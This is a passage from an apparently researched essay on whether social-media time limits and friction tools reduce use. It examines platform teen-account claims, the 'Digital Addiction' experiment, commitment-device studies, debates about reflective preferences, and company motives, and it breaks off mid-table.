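After the 2026 audit, a Meta spokesperson said that teenagers were "spending less time on Instagram at night" because of Teen Accounts, as quoted in Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims*. The spokesperson gave no figure or baseline, and did not mention daytime use or whether teenagers had switched to another app. Teen Accounts also mute notifications overnight, so a real reduction could be due to the muting rather than to any limit or reminder.

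TikTok (2025) reported that nearly 40 per cent of people who came across its Well-being Missions, a set of activities meant to encourage balanced habits, chose to explore them. The company later reported that more people were returning to its new well-being page than to the old settings menu. People who return to the page may be taking more control of their time, or they may just be using TikTok more.

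Fairplay wants regulators to ask Meta how many reminders teenagers snooze, how many teenagers close the app after seeing one, and how long they stay away. These numbers would be useful, and Meta can presumably get them from its own records. But regulators couldn't tell from them what would have happened without the reminder, since some of the teenagers who close the app were about to leave anyway.

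To find out whether its limit cuts time spent, a company would have to switch the limit on for some teenagers and off for others at random, and follow both groups for months. It would also need to report light and heavy users separately, because an average could hide opposite effects. Time on other apps matters too, and a platform can't see most of that in its own data. Researchers have run randomised trials with their own tools, and the results are more encouraging. Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports that people who were offered a way to set limits cut their use significantly and persistently.

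## Do limits work when they are hard to override?

Limits that are hard to override can cut use a good deal, at least among adults who set their own limits. In a 2020 experiment, people given a tool for setting such limits spent 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, less on six popular apps, and most of the effect lasted for the full 12 weeks. It is less clear how much the difficulty of overriding contributed, because the experimenters had not published a comparison by difficulty as of June 2026.

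*Digital Addiction*, by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports the experiment. They discuss its policy implications in the 2026 Brookings brief.

### How the experiment worked

Allcott and colleagues recruited American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phone use. Participants had to own an Android phone and install Phone Dashboard, an app built for the study, which logged what was on the screen every five seconds. The analysis covers 1,933 people with an average age of 34. The researchers targeted six apps because people found them especially tempting: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants initially spent 153 minutes a day on these six, which did not include TikTok.

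The researchers tested a payment for using the six apps less and a tool for setting limits. They randomly assigned a quarter of participants to the payment and, in a separate draw, 60 per cent to the limit tool, so some people got both and some got neither. The experiment ran in three-week periods.

| Weeks | Payment group | Limit group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No treatment | No treatment |
| 4–6 | Knew that payments were coming | Could set limits |
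| 7–9 | Earned $2.50 for each hour of reduced use | Could set limits |
| 10–15 | No payment | Could set limits |

People received $50 for each hour they cut from their average daily use, up to $150. Someone with a benchmark of three hours a day who averaged two over the 20 days that counted would save 20 hours and earn $50, or $2.50 for each hour saved.

Phone Dashboard let the limit group set a daily allowance for each app. Changes took effect the next day, so nobody could raise an allowance in the middle of a session. When the time ran out, the app closed. Another random draw split the limit group into five roughly equal parts, with different rules for getting more time. People in one part could get extra minutes immediately, those in three others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and those in the fifth could get no more time that day. Anyone could opt out of the limits permanently,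 and about 4 per cent did.

Setting a limit was optional, but the surveys asked people how much time they would like to spend on each app, then encouraged them to enter those figures as limits.

### How far use fell

About 89 per cent of the limit group at some point set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had one in the last three weeks. By contrast, Instagram's and TikTok's optional reminders reached less than 2 per cent of users. Allcott and colleagues suspect that their tool would have had a smaller effect if they had made it available without the guided set-up.

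Use of the six apps fell by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks and by an average of 22 minutes a day over all 12 weeks. In the final week, nine weeks after the last survey that walked people through setting limits, use was still down by 19 minutes a day, so the effect was probably not just novelty.

People chose much stricter limits than the result suggests. The limits would have cut 53 minutes a day from their earlier use across all apps if no one had overridden them. The actual fall was smaller mainly because people asked for extra time.

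Some of the saved time also went to other apps. The limit group spent 12 more minutes a day on phone apps outside the six, where people were less likely to have set limits. By their own estimates, they also spent about four more minutes a day using the six services on other devices, such as laptops, though that figure is only marginally significant. Subtracting both from the 22 minutes leaves a reduction in screen time of roughly six minutes a day. Someone who swaps Facebook for an audiobook app may be happy with the change, but someone who wanted less screen time overall would get much less than 22 minutes.

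The payment had a larger effect. While it lasted, people used the six apps 56 minutes a day less, or 39 per cent, and did not detectably switch to other phone apps. After the money stopped, their use stayed 19 minutes a day lower for three weeks, and 12 minutes lower for the three weeks after that. This lasting reduction is the main evidence that using these apps is partly a habit.

TikTok's default limit, by comparison, coincided with a 1.4 per cent fall in teenagers' average use. The difference can't all be attributed to friction, meaning anything that makes continuing slower or more effortful, because the experiment's participants were adults who chose their own limits, with help, for several apps at once, while the teenagers were given a limit that TikTok had set for its own app.

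### The comparison that is still missing

The group that could override immediately had the limit most like a platform's soft limit. Comparing it with the other four groups would show what effect the wait has, and in their 2020 analysis plan the researchers said they would make this comparison for both time spent and overriding. Allcott and colleagues left the results for a separate paper, "Flexibility through Delay". In June 2026 the Brookings brief listed that paper as in preparation.

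The published average is compatible with very different answers. If the immediate-override group didn't cut its use at all, the other four groups must have averaged

22 × 5 ÷ 4 = 27.5 minutes a day

If that group cut its use as much as the others did, all five groups averaged a cut of 22 minutes and the delay made no difference. The experiment is probably large enough to tell these two cases apart. Each of the five had about 230 people, and a rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the estimate for any one group would be accurate to within about six minutes.

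Even a strong result for immediate overriding would be hard to apply to TikTok or Instagram. The participants who could override immediately had chosen their own limit, and they had to enter how many extra minutes they wanted before continuing. A teenager who types a passcode to dismiss a limit that TikTok picked has chosen neither the limit nor the amount of extra time.

We have good theoretical reason to expect a delay to help. Anna broke Monday's plan on Tuesday night only because the pleasure of scrolling had become immediate. Suppose that when she reaches her limit, she can get more time only after waiting 20 minutes. If pleasure 20 minutes away no longer feels immediate, her sum is negative again, as it was on Monday, and she puts the phone down. If she has to answer her sister, she can still wait.

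The necessary wait depends on how quickly temptation fades. If two minutes is enough, an app can protect users nearly as well as a lockout would, with little of the inconvenience. If the urge lasts half an hour, even the 20-minute delay is too short. The Brookings brief calls this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. People override a limit when doing so is too easy, but they may abandon the tool if they can never override it.

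There is some reassuring evidence on abandonment. According to the experiment's appendix, 93 per cent of people with no override completed the final survey, compared with 95 per cent of those who could override at once, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers paid participants $25 to stay to the end, which no commercial app does.

### What people would give up to keep the tool

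After people had used the limits for three weeks, the researchers asked how much the tool was worth to them. On each row of a list, people chose between keeping the tool for another three weeks and giving it up for a sum of money, which started at $20 and fell row by row to just below zero. The row where they switched from taking the money to keeping the tool showed how much they valued it.

On average, participants would forgo $4.20 for the tool, or about 20 cents a day. While 58 per cent would forgo at least some money and 20 per cent more than $10, the other 42 per cent put no value on it. Choices took effect for only about one participant in 500, picked in advance by a computer, so a careless answer was unlikely to cost anyone much. Still, people who valued the tool more tended to set stricter limits and to want to cut their use more, although both links were weak.

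The theory predicts that people who expect to give in to temptation will be willing to pay for restriction. Whether this willingness also proves what they want on reflection is a separate question. The theory also fits the choices people made between the payment scheme and a fixed sum, where 24 per cent said they wanted the scheme as an incentive to use their phone less, even if it might earn them less money.

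### Did people feel better?

The limits helped modestly, mainly with how people felt about their phones. The surveys included 16 questions adapted from two standard addiction scales, such as how often people lost sleep to late-night use or used their phone for longer than intended. Other questions covered how much people would ideally have changed their use, whether their phone made life better, and how they had been feeling.

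| Outcome | Effect of the limit tool | Effect of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between actual and ideal phone use | 5.1 percentage points smaller | 9.0 percentage points smaller |
| Addiction score (0 to 16) | 0.21 lower | 0.44 lower |
| Phone makes life better (−5 to +5) | 0.33 higher | 0.04 higher (not significant) |
| General wellbeing, in standard deviations | 0.04 higher (not significant) | 0.09 higher |

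A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary, and 0.09 of one is small. The payment's effect on wellbeing also becomes less certain after a correction for testing several outcomes at once. The effect came mostly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment significantly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

Small gains in wellbeing don't necessarily mean the limits were too weak. According to the Brookings brief, paying people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in an earlier experiment improved a similar index by the same 0.09 standard deviations. A later experiment, in which people stayed off Facebook or Instagram for an additional five weeks, produced an improvement of about 0.05.

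The limit tool reduced use less than half as much as the payment did, but only the limit tool improved people's opinions of their phones. One guess is that choosing which apps to restrict let people keep the use they valued. Another is that they liked feeling in control. Some participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Both treatments gave the most help to the people who seemed to need it. On an index combining these survey measures, the effects were two to three times as large among people who had shown more interest in cutting down at the start or had scored higher on addiction. A soft limit seemed most likely to fail for these people, but the evidence doesn't show which of the five override rules helped them.

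The change in ideal use is probably the most useful evidence about what users endorse. Looking back on the first three weeks of limits, people with the tool said they would ideally have used their phones 9.5 per cent less, compared with 15 per cent less for people without it. The tool therefore closed a bit over a third of the gap between how much people used their phones and how much they said they wanted to.

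### A model of habit and temptation

The experiment measured effects over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues built an economic model based mainly on habit and temptation to estimate how much of people's use comes from self-control problems in the long run.

Habit works through what the model calls a habit stock, a running total of past use that fades over time:

sₜ₊₁ = ρ(sₜ + xₜ)

Here xₜ is use in one three-week period, sₜ is the stock at its start, and ρ is the share that carries over to the next period. The larger the stock, the more a person enjoys, or at least wants, further use. The full expression for the benefit from the apps in a given period is:

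u = (η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

Because η is negative, each extra hour is worth less than the one before. The strength of habit, ζ, is how much the stock raises the value of further use. The stock may also help or harm the person directly, through φ. How much the person likes the apps regardless of the stock is ξ, and the price of using them is p, which is normally zero.

Temptation, γ, is an extra pull that people feel only in the moment. When they plan ahead, they want to maximise u, but when the time comes, they act as if they were maximising u + γx. Temptation has much the same effect as the present-bias weight in Anna's sums, but γ is measured in dollars per hour. If Anna thinks on Monday that an hour of scrolling on Tuesday would leave her 50 cents worse off, and γ is $1.09, that hour will feel worth 59 cents to her on Tuesday.

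People may not foresee all of this, so the model separates the temptation they feel from the temptation they expect. It treats habit differently because of how people behaved in the weeks before the payments began. Someone who takes habit into account should cut down early, because a weaker habit makes it easier to earn the money later. According to the model, a fully forward-looking group would have cut its use by about 16 minutes a day, but the payment group cut its use by about two minutes a day in the second half of the waiting period.

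Yet participants understood the effect of habit, correctly predicting that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. The researchers therefore model them as knowing about habit but largely ignoring it when they decide whether to keep scrolling. In a simpler version of the model, they ignore it completely, and the results hardly change.

### From 24 minutes to 31 per cent

In the simpler version, each parameter can be calculated from a result of the experiment with ordinary arithmetic. The payment shows how people respond to a price. Forgoing a $2.50 reward for an hour of use reduced use by 55.9 minutes a day, or 22.4 minutes per dollar. The other estimates use that ratio to convert minutes into dollars.

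| What the researchers observed | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The limit tool cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks | Temptation | 24.3 ÷ 22.4 = $1.09 an hour |
| People with neither treatment used the apps 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted | Unforeseen temptation | 6.1 ÷ 22.4 = $0.27 an hour |
| The payment's effect went from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then 12.3 | Habit | An extra minute a day adds 0.34 minutes in the next period and 0.10 in the one after |

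People thus foresaw about three-quarters of their temptation, so they wanted limits but still scrolled more than they expected.

Habit then magnifies the effect of temptation. If temptation disappeared, use would first fall by 24.3 minutes a day. The lower use would weaken the habit, which would lower use again. For each minute of lasting reduction, the later effects of 0.34, 0.10 and so on add up to about 0.49 minutes. Calling the total long-run reduction R gives:

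R = 24.3 + 0.49R

R = 24.3 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 48 minutes a day

The 48 minutes is 31 per cent of the 153 minutes a day that people started at. This is the paper's estimate of how much of their use of the six apps is due to self-control problems.

The effect varied widely around the average. The Brookings brief reports an effect of under ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. It concludes that tools people can choose for themselves may suit the problem better than a uniform rule.

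### What the estimate rests on

About half of the 31 per cent is an extrapolation. The limit tool directly reduced use by 24 minutes, or 16 per cent. The rest comes from the habit calculation, which assumes that cutting down with a limit weakens a habit just as cutting down for money does. If it did, the limit's effect should have grown over the 12 weeks as habits faded, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that habit may respond differently to limits, or that people's motivation declined enough to hide the effect of fading habits. Until someone resolves this, 16 per cent is the safer figure for what limits achieved, though 31 per cent is a plausible projection.

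The researchers also assume that the limit tool removed all temptation. They call this conservative because, if people still gave in sometimes, temptation must be stronger than the limit's effect implies. As a test, they suppose that the tool removed only 38.5 per cent of temptation, the same share by which it closed the gap between actual and ideal use. This raises the estimate of temptation from $1.09 an hour to $2.82. Putting $2.82 through the same long-run formula gives a reduction in use of about 123 minutes a day, or roughly 80 per cent. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the model's straight-line relation between price and use becomes unreliable for such large changes.

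The estimate could also be too high, because the model counts all of the reduction caused by a limit as temptation removed. A limit can also prevent use that people would have approved of in advance, such as looking up a recipe in a browser after the allowance has run out. A long wait may deter people simply because it is annoying.

Participants' own valuations of the tool provide a partial check. In the model, a tempted person loses almost nothing on the first excess minute of scrolling, but the loss rises to a rate of $1.09 an hour by the last. The average loss is therefore half that rate, over 24.3 excess minutes a day. That comes to about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants put on the tool. The match is encouraging, but the calculation ignores habit, and both figures come from the same people.

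Participants were younger than American adults in general, and more often women and college-educated. Adjusting for these differences increases the estimated effect, but no adjustment can correct for whatever led people to join a study and let an app log their screens. The experiment also took place in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more. It treats each person separately, though one person's posting may draw in their friends.

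The 2026 brief updates the estimated loss from overuse to $20.3 billion a year across 254 million American users. It also cites estimates that platforms each provide American users with benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, so people can value an app highly and still use it too much. The brief adds that short videos have spread widely since 2020, which may have changed how strong the temptation is.

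The brief is cautious about applying the findings to teenagers, whom most of the lawsuits concern. The results were similar for participants under 30, but the experiment included nobody under 18. The brief says younger people may be more prone to forming habits and less aware of their own temptation. They may also not yet have settled views about how much social media is good for them, and so may show little demand for limits. The brief suggests that platforms and phone makers could regularly prompt people to set limits, or supply default limits that users can adjust or turn off.

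### Other kinds of friction

Usage limits interrupt people who are already absorbed in an app, while the commercial app one sec delays them before they start. For example, when a user taps on Instagram, one sec makes them wait a few seconds and then asks whether they still want to open it. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), David Grüning and co-authors followed 280 of its users for six weeks. The users gave up on 36 per cent of their attempts to open a targeted app, and by the end they were making 37 per cent fewer attempts than in the first week. Overall, actual openings fell by 57 per cent.

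This result looks far better than the 16 per cent in *Digital Addiction*, but it counts openings rather than time spent, and the two can differ a lot. Suppose someone opens Instagram 20 times a day, 15 times for ten seconds and five times for 20 minutes. If the pause prevents 12 of the short visits, openings fall by 60 per cent, but time spent falls by only two minutes out of more than 100. The six-week study also had no comparison group without the pause, its participants had sought out the app, and one co-author had created the app.

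The pause seems to work mainly while it is switched on. Usage logs from 1,039 people who had installed one sec suggest that their use rose when they switched the pause off and soon fell again when they switched it back on. If the pause had broken a habit, one would expect use to climb back more slowly, as it did after the payments in *Digital Addiction* ended.

Some tools help even though they are easy to override. Allcott and colleagues cite a smaller study by Ruru Hoong (2021) as an important forerunner. Hoong encouraged people to adopt soft commitment tools, which they could still override, and compared their actual use with their predicted and ideal use. The results pointed to significant self-control problems. The encouragement may explain why people in both studies took up tools that platform users mostly ignore.

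Rewards are another alternative to friction. Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell (2025), in *From Distraction to Dedication*, tested an app that rewarded students at a large public university for leaving their phones alone in class. Students who used it reported better focus, attended more classes and were more satisfied with their studies. Their grades were slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also seem to have spent less time studying outside class, particularly on campus. Measuring only phone use in class would have missed part of the effect, just as measuring only Facebook use would have missed the minutes that moved to other apps.

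*Achieving Digital Wellbeing Through Digital Self-control Tools* (2023), a meta-analysis by Alberto Monge Roffarello and Luigi De Russis, estimates the average effect of these tools on time spent on unwanted technology use. Because the average combines timers, lockouts and other designs, it can't show whether tools that are harder to override work better. The designs in the table below show why the effect of friction is hard to isolate. Monge Roffarello and De Russis called for longer studies and standard measures.

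| Design | What a person must do to continue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's default limit | Enter a passcode | Teenagers' average time down 1.4% |
| One sec | Wait a few seconds before opening | Openings down 57% |
| Phone Dashboard limits | Depending on the group, ask for more time, wait up to 20 minutes or stop for the day | Time on six apps down 16% |
| Payment | Forgo $2.50 an hour | Time on six apps down 39% |

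The effects don't increase steadily with the amount of friction. The rows also differ in who chose the tool, when it interrupts and what the researchers measured, so only a comparison within one experiment, such as the unpublished one between override delays, can show how much the friction itself adds.

All these designs leave the targeted apps as they are. Timko and Adena (2026) changed the app itself in a field experiment, reported in *The impact of behavioral design and users’ choice on smartphone app usage*. People spent twice as long on a version with behavioural design (features intended to increase engagement) as on a version without it. When the researchers explained the features simply and let people adjust them, time spent fell and people were willing to pay more for the app. If that result holds for social media, some of the temptation that limits are meant to help people resist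 comes from features that companies could let users control.

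## Is wanting a limit good evidence of a reflective preference?

Wanting a limit is fairly good evidence that a person would like to use an app less, especially if they have to give something up to get it, but it is poor evidence of how much less. We can infer almost nothing from someone not asking for a limit.

### Why a limit counts for more than a survey answer

Anna can tell a survey that she spends too long on TikTok without giving anything up, and saying so may make her feel better about herself. But if she sets a lockout on Monday for Tuesday night, she accepts in advance that she will miss the videos her sister sends. If she gives up anything to have fewer options, she presumably expects that she would otherwise act against her own plan. Most participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment met this test, since they would give up some money to keep their limit tool.

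Accepting a limit is weak evidence of a reflective preference if people give up almost nothing by accepting it, as when anyone can dismiss the limit with a passcode. In an experiment by the economist Ned Augenblick and others, demand for restrictions fell substantially once people had to pay even a small price for them, though a study of drinkers in India by Frank Schilbach found no such drop. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) cites both results and is the best test so far of what demand for commitment means, but it studied gym visits rather than phone use.

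### Wanting to go to the gym both more and less

In the experiment, 1,248 members of a fitness centre in the American Midwest chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Most also faced the same choice for 8 and 16 visits. The conditional offer could never pay more than the certain one, so the only obvious reason to take it was to push oneself to exercise. Even so, 64 per cent took it at 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16.

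The researchers then reversed the offer, so people would get the $80 only if they stayed below the threshold. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, depending on the threshold. Nearly half of those who had taken a contract for more visits also took the one for fewer visits at the same threshold. A person may want a push to make at least 12 visits or a push to make fewer, but it makes no sense to want both.

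Inattention explains very little of this. Demand for the "fewer" contracts fell only from 31 to 30 per cent when Carrera and colleagues excluded everyone who failed an attention or comprehension check or picked an obviously worse option. They propose instead that people judge complicated offers imprecisely, and that some like saying yes or trust that anything they are offered must be useful.

Even purely random mistakes inflate demand when few people truly want something. Suppose 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time. The share who take it is

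0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14 per cent

About two-thirds of the takers would then be people who didn't want it.

A second measure showed that the members did want to exercise more. Someone who expects to visit the gym eight times should value an extra $1 per visit at about $8. If she values it at $10, the other $2 is what she would pay for the incentive to go more often. This amount is called the behaviour change premium, and it averaged between $1.78 and $3.00 for each additional visit. But people with a high premium were hardly more likely to take the contracts, so the contracts were a bad way of detecting the wish to exercise more.

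The contracts were also a bad way of satisfying that preference. The researchers gave the 12-visit contract to some members at random. It added 3.5 visits among members who had wanted the contract and 4.0 among those who had not. About 35 per cent of those who wanted it missed the target and lost the $80. According to the researchers' model, people who chose this contract ended up $18.69 worse off on average, even after counting the health benefits.

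### Does the gym result carry over to screen time?

The gym result applies only in part to app limits, and Carrera and colleagues warn that other contracts and behaviours may give different results. A gym member who catches flu can lose $80. Someone whose app closes after 40 minutes usually loses much less, so fewer people should regret setting a limit. Time also helps to separate mistakes from real wishes. Most people with the tool in *Digital Addiction* still had a limit tight enough to matter at the end of the experiment. Anyone who had set one by accident would probably have noticed when Instagram closed, and could have raised it for the next day.

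However, the *Digital Addiction* surveys encouraged people to set limits, so participants could easily have done so to please the researchers. This is a common weakness in studies of commitment. Of the 33 that Carrera and colleagues reviewed, only 17 mentioned confusion, a wish to please or similar explanations.

People who find a platform's optional reminder on their own are much less exposed to this problem, because no researcher is questioning them. Adoption on Instagram and TikTok, though rare, may therefore be better evidence of what adopters want than the more common adoption in experiments. To find out how much noise there is, researchers could copy the gym design and also offer people a tool that commits them to using an app *more*. If many of those who asked for a limit also took that tool, we should trust the demand for limits much less.

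### People who need a limit and don't ask for one

The gym experiment also estimated how well people understand their present bias. The average present-bias weight, β, was 0.55, but people behaved as though they expected it to be 0.84, so they foresaw only about a third of their bias. Without payment, they expected to visit the gym 11.5 times in four weeks but went 7.2 times.

Nobody knows whether the same figures apply to scrolling, but they show how a person with a serious problem can see no use for a limit. Anna gains 10 from an hour of late scrolling and loses 14 the next day. With a perceived β of 0.84, she predicts on Monday that on Tuesday night the hour will feel worth

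10 − 0.84 × 14 = −1.76

She expects to put the phone down unaided, so a lockout looks pointless. With her actual β of 0.55, the hour feels worth

10 − 0.55 × 14 = +2.3

and she scrolls. A platform would record her as a user who had seen the limit and declined it.

Someone who is partly aware of the problem may choose a limit that is too weak. Suppose Anna's true β is 0.6 but she thinks it is 0.7. She predicts a pull of 0.2 on Tuesday night, so a reminder that annoys her by 1 seems more than enough. The real pull is 1.6, so she taps through the reminder. She is worse off than if she had never set it, because she has the annoyance as well as the late night.

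Something similar may have happened to savers in Anett John's field experiment, *When Commitment Fails* (2019). Low-income bank clients chose a savings plan and the penalty for breaking it. Savings rose a good deal on average, but 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set their penalties too low.

Greater awareness doesn't always increase demand either. In the later rounds of the gym study, half the participants saw a record of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. Their behaviour change premium rose from $0.66 to about $2.02 for each extra dollar per visit, so they wanted more help. Yet their demand for the "more visits" contracts fell by 8 percentage points. They may have realised that they would often miss the target and lose the money.

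Low adoption of a usage limit could therefore mean that users are content, that they are overconfident, or that they correctly believe this particular limit wouldn't work. Mosseri's remark that most teenagers didn't want Take a Break fits all three explanations.

### Films that people rent and put off watching

Even if the demand is neither a mistake nor politeness, and Anna sincerely believes that she wants to spend her evenings differently, she may be wrong about herself. People tend to describe their tastes as more serious than they are, and a limit that Anna sets for an idealised version of herself may not suit her.

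The closest evidence comes from *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009), a study of an Australian company that rented out DVDs by post. Customers kept an ordered list of films they wanted and could hold three at a time for as long as they liked without late fees. They chose what to rent days or weeks ahead, but chose what to watch on the night. The data covered 101,545 rentals by 4,474 customers over four months in 2006.

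They placed each film on a scale from "want" (mainly fun now) to "should" (mainly worthwhile later). *Alien vs. Predator*, a violent science-fiction horror film, was at one end, and *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, was at the other. They predicted that customers would put off watching "should" films and so keep them longer. Customers did, but only slightly. Under their model, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* about a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films in succession, they returned them in the opposite order 13.3 per cent of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3 per cent if it was not.

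Milkman and colleagues attribute this to present bias. On that account, a customer would be better off for having seen the documentary, but she chooses the thriller each night because its rewards are immediate. The data fit a less flattering account equally well, since it also predicts that she would keep the documentary for longer. On this second account, she orders documentaries because she likes to think of herself as someone who watches them, and she would not be especially glad to have watched one.

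The scale can't be used to choose between the two accounts because the customers didn't rate the films themselves. The researchers had 145 American volunteers rate films, and used the ratings for 500 of those films to predict scores for the rest from details such as genre and age. The scores reflect what other people consider worthwhile, and an individual renter in Perth may have disagreed.

Two further results suggest present bias. As customers gained experience, they held highbrow films for less extra time but didn't order fewer of them. If they had ordered these films only to flatter themselves, we might expect them to tire of filling one of their three slots with films they didn't watch. And when the researchers asked 121 people why they had watched a "want" film before a "should" film they had rented earlier, 64.5 per cent answered that the "want" film was more appealing at the time.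 But 31.4 per cent had been saving the "should" film for the right mood, which could be sensible. The survey is also weak evidence against self-flattery, because none of its three options let people say that they had never much wanted to see the "should" film.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes how one co-author's first DVD order from Netflix was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which went back unwatched four months later. The co-author finally saw it on a 15-hour flight. One could conclude that the wish to watch it had been sincere all along and only needed competing options removed, or that this person would watch the film only when confined to a seat for hours with little else to do.

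Usage limits raise the same difficulty. People in *Digital Addiction* cut their use by much less than their limits implied, because they kept asking for more time. These requests may all have been lapses, in which case people wanted something close to the full cut, or some may have been sensible corrections to limits that demanded more discipline than they wanted. The best way to find out is to ask people whether they are glad of the stricter limits after living with them. The closest evidence is that people with the tool later reported a smaller gap between their actual and ideal use, which suggests that at least part of their wish to cut back was genuine.

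### Does the planner have the last word?

Even if a limit accurately records what Anna wants when she plans on Monday, we still need a reason why that preference should override what she wants on Tuesday. Both preferences are hers, and on Tuesday she really does enjoy the videos.

Many behavioural economists answer that Tuesday's choice is a mistake. They ask what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited ability to think and complete self-control, and treat that as her true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, taking the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman. They argue that it pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists can describe the shell in detail, but they only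 assume that the agent inside exists, and have no psychological account of how it would form preferences.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who were given a mug and asked for a selling price valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, so the difference reflects some kind of error. But the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct price.

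In one study, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even for delivery at the same hour. How they felt when choosing affected the choice, even though they chose well in advance. Similarly, a limit that Anna sets after a bad night may be stricter than one she sets on a cheerful Sunday, and it isn't obvious that either shows what she wants on reflection.

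Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity. Late scrolling is sometimes similar. If autoplay keeps Anna on the app past midnight without her noticing the time, she has missed a fact she would have cared about. But if she looks at the clock, thinks about the morning and carries on, it is much harder to say what she has got wrong.

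The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel had already proposed a more cautious method in 2009. Under their rule, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, economists may set some aside, but only with independent evidence that the person misunderstood the situation. Anna chooses to stop scrolling on Monday and to continue on Tuesday, so if she knows what time it is, neither option counts as better. If she lost track of time, Tuesday's choice can be set aside, and stopping counts as better. This seems right to me in principle, but it leaves undecided many of the cases that limits are meant for. Carrera and colleagues, who use the long-run self as their standard, list Bernheim and Rangel's challenge among the caveats to their results.

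Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner agent. He relies on structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how well she reasons. Anna's plan to stop conflicts with her choice to continue, and we can see this without assuming an inner agent. But she could resolve the conflict by either dropping the plan or keeping to it, so structural rationality alone doesn't favour the limit.

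Brown gives reflection more authority. He holds that the desires people endorse on reflection are part of who they are, even when they fail to act on them, and he treats the *Digital Addiction* results as a straightforward case of that failure. This is too hasty, because people can also reject their own plans on reflection. In one of Brown's own examples, a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents now wishes she were a painter. Her career was the sort of deliberate, long-term choice that a planner makes. Anna's limit could be similar if she set it because her mother kept complaining about her phone.

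Brown also accepts that people form some reflective desires only when somebody asks. In his example, the lawyer may have discovered her wish to paint when a colleague asked whether she had always seen herself practising law. Similarly, a prompt asking Anna how long she would like to spend on TikTok could create the preference it was meant to record. Brown doesn't think this makes such desires fake, as long as they rest on accurate self-understanding. If he is right, a limit deserves more weight when the person has seen how she actually spends her time and would choose much the same limit on another day.

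### When the trouble is that everyone else is there

Some reflective preferences can't show up in a personal limit because they concern what other people do. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied such preferences in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, through experiments with college students whose answers could have real consequences for them. The experiments used two measures of how much TikTok and Instagram were worth to the students.

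The standard way to measure an app's value is to estimate what it is worth to one person while everyone else keeps using it. By that measure, both platforms made students better off. But a popular app can also harm people who don't use it, for instance by leaving them out. When the researchers took that harm into account, the value of both platforms became negative. Many active users would have preferred the platform not to exist. *Product market traps in social media*, the researchers' 2026 summary for Brookings, describes such users as feeling compelled to take part.

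An invented example shows how someone can value an app and still wish it didn't exist. Maya is a student whose friends all use Instagram. The table shows the value of each situation to her, compared with a world without Instagram.

| Situation | Value to Maya |
|---|---|
| Everyone uses Instagram, including Maya | −$10 |
| Everyone uses it except Maya | −$50 |
| Nobody uses it | $0 |

If her friends stay, Maya would need at least $40 to leave Instagram, because leaving takes her from −$10 to −$50. By the standard measure, Instagram is therefore worth $40 to her. Yet she would pay up to $10 for it to disappear for everyone. Both figures are accurate, because the first applies when only she leaves and the second when everyone does.

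Maya holds the same view on Monday and on Tuesday night, so her problem isn't present bias, and she has no later change of mind to guard against. A personal lockout would work as designed and still leave her $40 worse off. A 30-minute limit might also leave her worse off, though by less, if her friends make their plans while she is away. She therefore has good reason not to set a limit, and a company that looked only at her settings and screen time would conclude that she was satisfied.

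The study covers only college students and two apps, so it doesn't show how many fifteen-year-olds are in Maya's position. Anyone who is lacks the option to use Instagram less *if her friends do too*, which a personal time limit doesn't provide.

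## Why do companies offer limits?

Companies probably offer limits for several reasons, but internal documents and testimony disclosed in court suggest that their leaders approve only limits that reduce use slightly. TikTok explicitly aimed to build public trust, and Instagram apparently wanted protection from lawsuits. TikTok's staff also hoped to keep users for longer, and a year-long experiment at Facebook makes that plausible. Some employees at both companies wanted the tools to do more.

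### Four explanations and what they predict

A company might offer limits to keep users who would otherwise quit, to improve its reputation, to reduce legal and regulatory risk, or out of concern for users. These motives can coexist, because a company's engineers, lawyers and executives may want different things from the same tool. But each motive would lead to somewhat different choices.

| Motive | Design | Default | Measure of success |
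|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping users | Pleasant and easy to override | On if it stops enough people from leaving | Users who are still active months later |
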